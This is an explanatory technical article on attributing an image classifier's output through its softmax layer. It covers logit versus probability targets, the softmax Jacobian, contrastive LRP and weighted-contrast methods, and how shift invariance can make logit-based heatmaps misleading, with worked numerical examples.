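# Attributing a classifier's output through its softmax layer: how credit is split among classes, and what saturation does to it

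## Logits, softmax and what an attribution divides

Attribution in machine learning means dividing a model's output among the things that produced it. For a network that labels photographs, those things are usually pixels or units inside the network. Each gets a number, positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formally define an attribution as a vector of contributions to the prediction at one input, relative to a baseline input that represents the absence of signal. For photographs, they suggest a black image as the baseline.

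People want such numbers mostly to check a model. A network may predict that a patient is healthy because of clinical signs that a doctor would accept, or because of a quirk that happened to correlate with health in the training data. The prediction looks the same either way. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) give this as one reason for wanting an explanation.

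A classifier, however, produces a raw score and a probability for every class, so anyone dividing "the output" must first choose one of these numbers. The choice matters because of the function that turns the scores into probabilities.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier passes its input through a series of layers, each with many units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights learned in training, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. In most layers, the unit then applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer has one unit per class and doesn't apply this function. Its sums are the logits, written z, which are raw scores that can be negative and of any size. Statisticians use "logit" for the logarithm of a probability's odds, but in the literature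 on neural networks it usually means the raw score. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) examines an image classifier with 1,000 logits, for classes such as zebra, banjo and submarine.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a class t among n classes,

p_t = exp(z_t) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_n)).

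Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results add to one. For example, a network with three classes might produce logits of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 64.71, so the probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The first class's logit is 2 higher than the second's, so the first class is e² times as probable, or about 7.4 times. We call the first class the target, meaning the class whose prediction we want to explain, and the other two its rivals.

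### Gradients, shares and completeness

The oldest attribution tool is the gradient. It contains one derivative for each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the derivative is 0.13, raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.013.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to image classifiers. If a class's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates the class score, and the weights of that function are the score's gradient. One backward pass computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, and the magnitudes of these derivatives, displayed as an image, form a saliency map.

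A gradient describes what a change would do, which is a different matter from how much each input has contributed already. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show the difference with two investments. Suppose that capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar belongs in the second. Now suppose that the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, and $105,000 of it comes from the first. To get the contributions, one multiplies each derivative by the value of its input:

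attribution of input i = x_i × (derivative of the output with respect to x_i).

This is gradient times input, and here it ranks the two investments the opposite way from the gradient alone.

The two contributions, $105,000 and $10,000, add up to the whole capital. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The baseline here is an investor with nothing invested. Attributions without completeness may still rank the inputs, but they aren't shares of the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, notes that gradient times input has this property when the function is linear but usually loses it when the function is nonlinear.

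Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example of how gradient times input can fail. Their function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, although only x could have moved the output from 0 to 1. The softmax is also nearly flat where a probability is close to zero or one, which is called saturation.

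Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates shares by passing a score, called relevance, backwards from the output one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. In the basic rule, the relevance of a unit k is divided among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. If unit i has activation a_i and a connection of weight w_ik, its share is a_i w_ik divided by the sum of all such products arriving at k. A unit whose product has the opposite sign to that sum gets a negative share. The relevance entering a unit equals the relevance leaving it, which Samek and colleagues compare to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, so the relevance at the pixels adds up to the output score, apart from whatever the biases absorb. In the standard form, as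 Ancona and colleagues describe it, the target's output unit starts with its own score and every other output unit starts with zero. That score is normally a logit. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which used LRP on recordings of how people walk, accordingly describes the procedure as starting after any final softmax layer has been removed.

### The softmax Jacobian

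To explain a probability rather than a logit, we have to include the softmax layer, so we need its derivatives. There is one for each pair of a probability and a logit, and together they form a matrix called the softmax Jacobian. Deriving them takes only the quotient rule.

If S is the sum of the exponentials of the logits, then p_t = exp(z_t) / S. Each logit appears in exactly one term of S, so the derivative of S with respect to z_j is exp(z_j) for every class j.

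Start with the target's own logit. It appears in the numerator as well as in S, so the quotient rule gives

dp_t/dz_t = (exp(z_t) × S - exp(z_t) × exp(z_t)) / S².

The first term divided by S² is p_t, and the second is p_t squared. Hence

dp_t/dz_t = p_t - p_t² = p_t (1 - p_t).

A rival's logit z_s appears only in S. The numerator is constant, its derivative is zero, and what remains is

dp_t/dz_s = -exp(z_t) × exp(z_s) / S² = -p_t p_s.

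Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, combine the two cases in one formula, while Iwana and colleagues write them separately, as this section does. The same identity holds for any softmax. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies it to the softmax in a language model's attention, the mechanism that weights the earlier parts of a text.

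For the logits 4, 2 and 1 the whole table is as follows.

| | per unit of z_1 | per unit of z_2 | per unit of z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in p_1 | 0.132 | -0.096 | -0.035 |
| change in p_2 | -0.096 | 0.101 | -0.005 |
| change in p_3 | -0.035 | -0.005 | 0.040 |

The first row shows how fast the target's probability changes as each logit increases. The rate is 0.132 for the target's own logit, −0.096 for the stronger competing class's logit, and −0.035 for the weaker one's.

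For any logits, each row sums to zero, apart from rounding. In row t, each rival's entry is -p_t times that rival's probability. The rivals' probabilities sum to 1 - p_t, so their entries sum to -p_t (1 - p_t), which cancels the target's own entry. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged (shift invariance). Each column also sums to zero, because the probabilities always total one, so their changes must cancel.

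These rates are exact only at a single point and become less accurate away from it. Raising the first logit from 4 to 4.1 takes the target's probability from 0.844 to 0.857, a gain of 0.0127, compared with the 0.0132 predicted from the table. Raising it to 5 gives a probability of 0.936. This gain of 0.092 is well short of the predicted 0.132 because the curve has begun to flatten.

### Which number to divide

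*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that the backward pass starts from a single number at the output, whatever the method. We call this number the explained quantity, and LRP's credits sum to it exactly. The two obvious choices are the target's logit and its probability, and researchers have used both since they began making attribution maps.

Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit, both for saliency maps and for generating images that a network would score as highly as possible for a given class. They worried that an optimiser maximising the probability could succeed by lowering the scores of other classes, without making the image any more like the intended one. They also tried the probability and found the images less striking. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) examines both quantities and describes the probability's dependence on other classes more neutrally.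 A logit map shows the evidence for and against one class, regardless of the others. When a probability falls, there may be less evidence for the class, or a rival may have become more likely. The paper's logit maps for similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, looked much the same, while the probability maps looked rather different.

Researchers have not settled whether to explain the logit or the probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain the logit in any multiclass problem. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which presents a method for tracing a language model's output to its components, also stops at the logit, and acknowledges that the method therefore misses components that suppress an answer. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the probability. Lerma and Lucas generally favor the probability, but make an exception for methods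 whose gradients are prone to vanish.

Adding a layer below the three logits can show how much this matters. The layer has two hidden units, A with an activation of 2 and B with an activation of 1. A's weights to the three classes are 1, 0 and 0.5, B's are 2, 2 and 0, and there are no biases. The logits are therefore 4, 2 and 1, as before.

If we explain the target's logit, gradient times input credits A with 2 × 1 = 2 and B with 1 × 2 = 2, so the units look equally important. LRP gives the same answer, since each unit supplied half of the logit of 4.

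If we explain the target's probability, each unit's effect on every logit counts, weighted by the first row of the Jacobian. For A the derivative is 1 × 0.132 - 0.5 × 0.035, or about 0.114, and multiplying by its activation gives a credit of 0.23. B raises the target's logit twice as fast as A does, but it raises the stronger rival's logit as fast as the target's. Its derivative is 2 × 0.132 - 2 × 0.096, and its credit is about 0.07. A now gets more than three times as much credit as B. Iwana and colleagues object to plain LRP for this reason. In their toy network, a unit that feeds two classes strongly receives the most relevance, although it does little to distinguish them.

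The second answer is also flawed, because the softmax is nonlinear and the credits don't satisfy completeness. The credits of 0.23 and 0.07 add up to 0.30, which is neither the probability of 0.844 nor its rise of 0.51 from the one-third that each class would get if both units were inactive.

A class's logit divides cleanly, but it does not reflect the competing classes. The probability does, because it depends on every logit, but it does not divide cleanly, at least with this method. To attribute the probability, we therefore have to decide which logits should receive credit and how much each should get.

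## How the softmax gradient divides credit between a class and its rivals

The target's row of the softmax Jacobian determines both how credit is split among the classes and what saturation does to it. If p_t is the target's probability and p_j is a rival's, the row has a positive entry, p_t(1 − p_t), for the target's own logit and a negative entry, −p_t p_j, for each rival's. These entries sum to zero, so the target's positive entry equals the rivals' negative entries combined in size, and each rival's share of the negative total is proportional to its probability. All the entries approach zero as p_t approaches 1.

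Take anything that feeds the logits, such as a pixel or a hidden unit. By the chain rule, the gradient of the target's probability is the sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by its entry in the target's row:

grad p_t = p_t (1 - p_t) grad z_t - sum over rivals s of p_t p_s grad z_s.

Taking out p_t (1 - p_t) as a common factor leaves

grad p_t = p_t (1 - p_t) × [grad z_t - sum over rivals s of (p_s / (1 - p_t)) grad z_s].

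The fraction p_s / (1 - p_t), which we call the rival weight, is one rival's share of the probability that the target did not get. The rival weights add to one, so the sum inside the bracket is an average of the rivals' gradients, weighted by probability. The bracket is therefore the effect on the target's logit minus the weighted average effect on the rivals' logits.

The factor in front is always positive and is the same for every pixel and unit, so it scales the attributions without changing their signs or order. It peaks at 0.25 when the target's probability is one half, and approaches zero as the probability nears zero or one.

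In the running example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 gave probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The rivals share the remaining 0.156, so their weights are 0.114 / 0.156 = 0.731 and 0.042 / 0.156 = 0.269. A softmax over the two rivals alone gives the same numbers, so the weights don't depend on the target's logit.

Unit A, with an activation of 2, had weights of 1, 0 and 0.5 to the three classes. Its contrast is 1 - 0.269 × 0.5, or about 0.87. Unit B, with an activation of 1, had weights of 2, 2 and 0, so its contrast is 2 - 0.731 × 2, or about 0.54. Multiplying by the activations gives 1.73 for A and 0.54 for B, and multiplying these by the strength factor of 0.132 gives the earlier credits of 0.23 and 0.07. B gets less credit because it raises class 2's logit as fast as the target's, which cancels almost three quarters of its credit.

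Before we multiply by the strength factor, the two credits add up to 2.27, which is the target's logit of 4 minus the weighted average of the rivals' logits, 0.731 × 2 + 0.269 × 1 = 1.73. So in a linear layer without biases, the credits are shares of the target's lead over the weighted average of its rivals' logits.

*ECSEL* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) derives the identity for a classifier whose class scores are sums of power-law terms. It averages over all classes, including the target, and concludes that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the probability-weighted average effect. B barely meets this condition, with an effect of 2 on the target's logit against an average of 1.92. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), a paper on tumour typing, gives the two-class case, where the only rival has a weight of one and the bracket is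 grad z_1 - grad z_2.

*From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) uses a similar formula to explain why a data point belongs to one cluster and not another. It passes relevance back to each competing cluster in proportion to exp(-β a), where a is the activation of that competitor's unit and β sets how sharply the shares concentrate on the nearest competitors. If a is the target's logit minus the competitor's and β is 1, these shares equal the rival weights.

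### Three starting signals for relevance

LRP divides whatever relevance it starts with at the output units, so we can bring the rivals in just by changing the starting amounts.

Plain LRP, which starts with the target's logit alone, remains common. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025) describes such methods for language models as redistributing the prediction's logit, on the grounds that the logit relates directly to the prediction.

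Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that plain LRP produced almost the same map for every class. They trace this to how the inner layers pass relevance back. A unit that ReLU has set to zero receives none, and a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, passes relevance only to the unit that had that value. Neither rule depends on the class being explained, so the same pixels receive relevance for every class, in different amounts.

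Contrastive LRP compares how much relevance each input receives for the target class and for its rivals. For the class zebra, it constructs an opposite concept, "non-zebra", by spreading the zebra logit evenly over all the other classes. It runs LRP from both starting points, subtracts the second map from the first and replaces negative values with zero. Because LRP's output is proportional to its starting signal, one pass can replace the two if it starts from z_t at the target and -z_t / (n - 1) at each of the n - 1 rivals.

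Gu and colleagues offer a second version, which reverses the signs of the target's own weights in the last layer instead of using the other classes. Their rule for that layer passes relevance only through positive weights, so after the reversal relevance goes to the units that lowered the target's logit. This version also works for a unit in the middle of a network, where the other units in the layer don't form a natural set of rivals.

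Softmax-Gradient LRP, the method of Iwana and colleagues, starts from the target's row of the softmax Jacobian, so it penalizes a likely rival more than an unlikely one. It also sets negative values to zero at the end.

The table applies the three starting signals to the running example, before any negative values are removed.

| | class 1 (target) | class 2 | class 3 | credit of A | credit of B |
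|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LRP | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Contrastive LRP | 4 | -2 | -2 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax-Gradient LRP | 0.132 | -0.096 | -0.035 | 0.030 | -0.030 |

Both contrastive signals sum to zero. Because LRP preserves totals, the credits also sum to zero and are no longer shares of the logit.

Iwana and colleagues use two toy networks to show what they think is wrong with the older methods. In the first, plain LRP favours a unit shared by two classes, so it credits the third input although the first one produced the target's output. In the second, a hidden unit is closely tied to the target, but equal penalties from two other classes cancel its relevance entirely. Contrastive LRP then credits the third input when it should credit the second.

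The running example is an extreme case of this cancellation. Unit A receives 2 from the target and loses 2 to class 3, which leaves it with zero credit even though class 3 has a probability of only 0.042. Unit B also ends up with zero, because it receives 2 from the target and loses 2 to class 2.

With many classes, equal penalties have the opposite problem of giving a close rival almost no weight. In an image classifier with 1,000 classes, each of the 999 rivals carries about a thousandth of the penalty. Iwana and colleagues noticed that Contrastive LRP had more difficulty with the water ouzel in a dataset with about 60 bird classes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar.

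Softmax-Gradient LRP does better here because it ranks A above B. But it gives B negative credit even though B raised the target's probability. Without B, the logits would be 2, 0 and 1, and the target's probability would be 0.665 instead of 0.844. If A and B were the inputs, the final step would set B's credit to zero.

The error comes from combining the Jacobian with LRP's proportional shares. B added 2 to both the target's logit and class 2's, but it gets only half of the target's credit and takes all of class 2's penalty, because it supplied half of the target's logit and was the only unit contributing to class 2's. A Jacobian entry is a rate of change per unit of logit, so we have to multiply it by the logit to get an amount that LRP can divide. Starting from 4 × 0.132, -2 × 0.096 and -1 × 0.035 gives A 0.23 and B 0.07, which are the credits we found from the probability.

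Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), also object to Softmax-Gradient LRP, saying that its use of the softmax gradient only as initial relevance is not sufficiently justified. They pursue the same goal with a different method.

### Mean, max and weighted contrast

Wang and Wang start with any existing attribution method and apply it to each logit separately. Write φ_s for the attribution that a pixel or unit receives when we explain the logit of class s. They compare three ways of setting the target's attribution against the others:

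- mean contrast: φ_t minus the plain average of φ_s over all rivals;
- max contrast: φ_t minus φ_s for the likeliest rival only;
- weighted contrast: φ_t minus the average of φ_s over all rivals, using the rival weights.

For the running example, with gradient times input as the underlying method, the results are as follows.

| | credit of A | credit of B |
|---|---|---|
| no contrast | 2 | 2 |
| mean contrast | 1.5 | 1 |
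| max contrast | 2 | 0 |
| weighted contrast | 1.73 | 0.54 |

Mean contrast gives class 3 the same weight as class 2. Max contrast ignores class 3, so A's attribution is not reduced for raising class 3's logit. Max contrast also makes the maps for the two most probable classes exact negatives of each other, because each class is the other's most probable rival. Neither map contains any information about a third class, even if that class is almost as probable.

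Wang and Wang cite Contrastive LRP as an example of mean contrast, but the two differ slightly. Contrastive LRP propagates an equal share of the target's logit backwards from each rival, whereas mean contrast uses the rival's own logit. This is why the credits here are 1.5 and 1 rather than zero.

The weighted contrast matches the bracket in the factorised gradient, and Wang and Wang prove that this is more than a resemblance. Suppose that an attribution method is linear in the gradient, meaning that the attribution for a weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of their attributions. The chain rule writes the gradient of the probability as a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, so

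attribution of p_t = p_t (1 - p_t) × [φ_t - sum over rivals s of (p_s / (1 - p_t)) φ_s].

Explaining the probability thus gives the weighted contrast multiplied by the strength factor. A single backward pass from the target's probability gives the same picture as computing 1,000 maps and combining them.

### Methods that break the proof

The gradient itself satisfies the condition, and so does gradient times input. Many popular methods don't, usually because of one step near the end.

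Grad-CAM is the best-known case. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which outputs a stack of coarse maps, each showing where in the image some feature occurs. Grad-CAM averages the class score's derivatives over each map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps and applies a ReLU to the total. The ReLU is nonlinear and removes every region that counts against the class. If a region has an attribution of 2 for the target and -1 for its only rival, the contrast is 3. Applying the ReLU first changes the rival's -1 to 0, which reduces the contrast to 2. Wang and Wang drop the final ReLU so that the proof holds.

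Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tried to extend the result to more methods. XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, needed the same fix. FullGrad takes absolute values, which removes the signs that a contrast depends on. Without this step, the maps were entirely negative, and the researchers had to rescale the maps to see any contrast. They acknowledge that the change alters the method heavily.

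They also removed the ReLUs from gradient-weighted attention rollout, a method for transformers. It traces the influence of image patches by multiplying matrices from successive layers, each already weighted by a gradient. The contrastive maps looked sensible, but the proof doesn't cover them, because a product of several gradients is not linear in the gradient, even without the ReLUs.

Integrated gradients averages gradients over a series of inputs between a baseline and the actual input. Wang and Wang note that it reduces to gradient times input for a ReLU network without biases and a baseline of zero. This is true of a logit, which grows in proportion to the input along this path, but not of the probability, because the rival weights change on the way. In the running example, these weights start at 0.5 each, when all the logits are zero, and end at 0.731 and 0.269.

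### Shared features and distant rivals

If a feature adds equally to the logits of the target and one rival, and does not affect the other logits, the factorised gradient multiplies its credit by one minus the rival's weight. The feature loses nearly all its credit when the rival holds nearly all of the remaining probability, and almost none when the rival holds little of it.

Wang and Wang illustrate this with a photograph of a seabird, to which their classifier assigned a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. The ordinary Grad-CAM maps highlighted the bird for both species. They then blurred every region with a negative value for the albatross, which should have raised the albatross's probability. With the ordinary map, that probability fell below 0.05, because the regions left sharp favoured the fulmar even more. It rose to 0.835 when they used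 the weighted contrast.

Comparing classes through the softmax can help even without gradients. *Score-CAM* (2019) weights each feature map by the network's class score for the image when only the region highlighted by that map is left visible. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the explanation for "cat" highlighted both animals when the scores were logits, but using probabilities separated them, even though the network gave "dog" a higher probability.

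The contrast persists even when the target has no close rival, because the rival weights always add to one, however little probability the rivals share. If we add a bias of 10 to the target's logit in the running example, its probability rises above 0.9999 and the strength factor falls almost to zero. The rival weights are still 0.731 and 0.269, and the weighted contrast still gives A 1.73 and B 0.54.

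But in real classifiers the contrast often fades. Eriksson and colleagues looked at bird photographs in which the second most likely species had a probability below 0.1, and 0.01 on average. When that probability was close to zero, they could see no difference between the contrastive and ordinary maps. They suggest that the remaining probability is spread over many species whose attributions partly cancel, and that the dominant class already has much larger attributions than the others. If they are right, the contrast depends on how the remaining probability is spread, and a rival far less likely than the top class could still change the map considerably if it held most of that remainder.

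They also ask whether a contrast is useful when the network gives one class a very high probability. It may be useful if that class is wrong, because one would want to compare it with the correct class. But the correct class may have a tiny rival weight, so the standard weighted contrast would barely include it.

### Whether people want a contrast

Wang and Wang's case for their method is that someone who asks why an image belongs to a class is implicitly asking why it doesn't belong to another, a claim they support with work in philosophy and the social sciences. Xie, Li and colleagues make the same argument in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (2023), and cite a survey of more than 250 papers which found that people prefer contrastive explanations.

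There is also some direct evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, report that users were more confident with contrastive maps than with ordinary saliency maps, and Xie and colleagues found that people were better at matching contrastive maps to the right labels. Neither result quite establishes the claim, because users can become more confident without understanding more, and maps that differ from each other are easier to match to labels, whatever question people would have asked.

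Even if people want a contrast, they may not want it with all the rivals at once. Xie and colleagues discuss a photograph of several musical instruments, for which a network gave "cello" a probability of 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. Only the violin competes with the cello as a label for the same object, since the two guitars and the banjo are competing labels for a different one. Yet the rival weights give the guitars and the banjo 78% of the contrast and the violin 13%. The resulting map would mostly show where the cello is, and do little to explain why it isn't a violin.

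Xie and colleagues group together classes that the network often confuses, then make two comparisons. They first contrast the groups with each other, which locates the object, and then contrast the classes within a group, which shows what distinguishes them. To treat a group as a single class, they give it a logit equal to the logarithm of the sum of its members' exponentiated logits. The gradient of this logit is the average of the members' gradients, weighted by a softmax over the group. So if the underlying map is linear in the gradient, each comparison is a weighted contrast with a restricted set of rivals, followed by a ReLU.

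Other methods let the user choose the comparison. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), a user who wants to know why a car is classified as a "sports car" and not a "convertible" can explain the difference between those two outputs. The most influential unit in that example responds to the car's hard top. *DiffCAM* (2025) lets the user compare an image with all other classes, with one class or with a chosen set of examples.

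The choice of rival can reverse the ranking of A and B. In the running example, explaining the target's logit minus class 2's gives A a credit of 2 and B a credit of 0. Subtracting class 3's logit instead gives A 1 and B 2. The weighted contrast ranks A first because class 3 has less than two thirds of the rivals' total probability, but a user who cares about class 3 would need the contrast with that class, which ranks B first.

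## Why a logit on its own is an ambiguous thing to explain

Because softmax is shift-invariant, all the logits can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the prediction, so an attribution of a single logit may credit something that doesn't affect the output.

The proof takes one line. If we add the same amount c to every logit, and S is the original sum of exponentials, then the target's new probability is

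exp(z_t + c) / (e^c × S) = (e^c × exp(z_t)) / (e^c × S) = exp(z_t) / S = p_t.

Adding the same amount to every logit is also the only change that leaves all the probabilities the same, and *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language models choose tools, includes a proof. Since p_t = exp(z_t) / S, each logit equals log p_t + log S. Two sets of logits with the same probabilities can therefore differ only in log S, which is the same for every class.

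We can show how this affects attributions by adding a third unit, C, to the running example, with an activation of 1 and a weight of 3 to every class. The logits rise from 4, 2 and 1 to 7, 5 and 4, but the probabilities stay at 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, as they would for any activation of C. If we explain the target's logit with gradient times input, C gets a credit of 3 while A and B get 2 each, so the unit with no influence on the prediction ranks as the most important. If we explain the probability instead, C's credit is zero, because the target's row of the softmax Jacobian sums to zero.

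A common shift can also reverse the sign of a credit. If we remove C and lower all three of B's weights by 3, from 2, 2 and 0 to -1, -1 and -3, every logit falls by the same amount for any given input, so the classifier is unchanged. But B's credit for the target's logit changes from 2 to -1. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) describes the same effect in heatmaps, where a region that counted as evidence for a class can become evidence against it.

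Some models transform the logits before the softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that dividing all the logits by a constant preserves the invariance, but squashing each one with a tanh does not, because equal shifts before the tanh become unequal shifts after it. In a model that uses the tanh, the invariance applies only to the squashed values.

### Changing the gradients without changing the classifier

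The shift added to every logit can be any function g(x) of the input, not just a constant. It changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, which can be anything, but leaves the probabilities and their gradients the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" and may give little information about how the network distinguishes classes.

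The identity z_t = log p_t + log S splits a logit's gradient into two parts. The classifier's probabilities determine the gradient of log p_t, while a common shift can change the gradient of log S. In the running example, the derivative of the target's logit with respect to A is 1, of which 0.135 comes from log p_t and 0.865 from log S. The log p_t part is the contrast from the factorised gradient multiplied by 1 - p_t, so it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. For a very confident prediction, nearly all of the logit's gradient comes from log S, which the probabilities don't determine.

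Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* with VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations in the upper left corner of its final pooling layer across all channels, then added 10 times that sum to every logit. They ran Grad-CAM on the logits of the original and modified networks.

In the original network, the heatmap for "soccer ball" showed where the ball was. In the altered network, it highlighted the upper left corner, as did the heatmaps for "maze" in the same photograph and for a picture of a dog. The outputs hadn't changed, and neither had the heatmaps computed from the probabilities. A few pictures are enough because the algebra guarantees that the outputs stay the same.

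The bright corner is puzzling. Grad-CAM in its usual form averages the derivatives over each feature map, so the added term should raise the weight of every map equally and brighten any region with high total activation, not just the corner. We would expect a bright corner from HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies derivatives and activations position by position. With either method, the added term distorts the heatmap without affecting the prediction.

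LRP has the same problem. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two final layers for the same frozen network, differing only by a single vector added to the weights of every class. The two versions gave identical predictions for every image. The researchers then arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive LRP relevance for a class fell on the right image. The share was 65.7% for one version and 11.9% for the other.

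### Why the gradients look meaningful anyway

Saliency maps of ordinary networks often pick out the object, which is surprising if a logit's gradient can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the logits contain information about both what images of each class look like and how to tell the classes apart.

Suppose we read exp(z_t(x)) as proportional to the joint probability density of image x and class t. By Bayes' rule, the softmax is then the probability of the class given the image, so any softmax classifier contains an implicit model of its images. The gradient of z_t with respect to x is the gradient of the log-density of images in class t, which describes the changes that would make the image more typical of that class. Adding the same g(x) to every logit changes how common the image is in this model, but not the probability of each class given the image.

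Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that logit gradients look meaningful when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained in the ordinary way. The second used score matching, which fits the gradient of a log-density to data, to bring the implicit model closer to the real images. The third used a reversed objective to push it further away, and the fourth penalised large gradients.

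They first checked whether the training had worked. Starting from random inputs, they adjusted the pixels to raise a class's logit, then ran a separate classifier on the resulting images. It recognised 59% of those from the ordinary network, 73% from the score-matched one, 80% from the one with penalised gradients and 16% from the reversed one.

The attributions followed a similar pattern. When the researchers replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important, accuracy fell least for the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks and most for the reversed one. When they used all four sets of gradients to explain the ordinary network, those of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own did. This supports the idea that a good-looking map may reflect general information about images rather than how the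 particular classifier reaches its output.

The experiments explain ordinary networks less convincingly. The ordinary network's implicit model gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so it wasn't a good model of images. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why normal training would bring the two distributions together, though they suggest gradient descent may itself discourage large gradients. They advise against using logit gradients for interpretability but, if there is no alternative, recommend networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

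They caution that the alternative, explaining a probability, can give different gradients for two networks whose probabilities are almost the same. The gradients are guaranteed to match only when the probabilities are exactly the same everywhere. Similarly, adding a tiny but rapidly oscillating function to the training loss barely changes the loss but can change its gradient a great deal.

### How likely a shift is in ordinary training

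Lerma and Lucas altered their network by hand. They think the problem could also arise unintentionally, because the original and altered networks have the same loss, so training doesn't favor either. Further training wouldn't remove the added term, since the derivative of the loss with respect to a shift common to all the logits is zero.

But the same fact makes it hard for training to create a shift. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, studied the weights that connect one hidden unit to all the classes. For a single image, the loss gradient for each of these weights is the unit's activation multiplied by p_j - y_j, where y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the labels each sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero, and gradient descent changes the individual weights without changing their sum.

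Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Kunin and colleagues show mathematically that the sum then falls exponentially towards zero, at a rate that doesn't depend on the data. Their measurements on VGG-16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG19, closely matched this prediction.

Even without weight decay, the starting sum is usually small relative to the number of classes. If a unit has 1,000 independent random weights centred on zero, their average is typically about a thirtieth of the size of a single weight. So an ordinary network trained by gradient descent should have almost no unit like C, which raises all the logits equally. The argument is weaker for optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately and so don't preserve the sum exactly.

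Evidence from image classifiers also supports this. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compared ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps with heatmaps for the target's logit minus the average logit of the other classes. The comparison used 5,000 images and four networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference was below 0.001 for every network. We would expect this if the logits already averaged about zero, because subtracting their average would then change little.

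Gairola and colleagues suspect that shift invariance affects ordinary training. They froze all but the final layer of a network and trained that layer in two ways, once with the usual softmax loss and once with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, which isn't shift-invariant. Switching to the second loss raised the LRP localisation score from 52% to 92% for a network pretrained with DINO, which doesn't need labels, and from 19% to 51% for CLIP, which learns from images and captions.

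These improvements are large, but a common shift may not have caused them. If the softmax-trained layer started with small weights, its average weight should have stayed small. The cause may instead be that a logit measured against the average class gives positive credit to too many things. A patch of fur from a different animal may count in favour of "bighorn" just because it looks more like a bighorn than like the average of 1,000 classes. Subtracting the average weights from the softmax-trained layer and repeating the test would help distinguish the two explanations.

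### Subtracting the average logit

DeepLIFT, a method that explains a change in output relative to a reference input, includes a simple repair. In the first version, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, noted that a unit with the same weight to every class has no effect on the softmax. They subtracted each unit's average weight over the n classes from its weights in the last layer. In the later version, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, subtracted the average contribution instead:

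adjusted contribution to class t = contribution to t - (1/n) × (sum of the contributions to all n classes).

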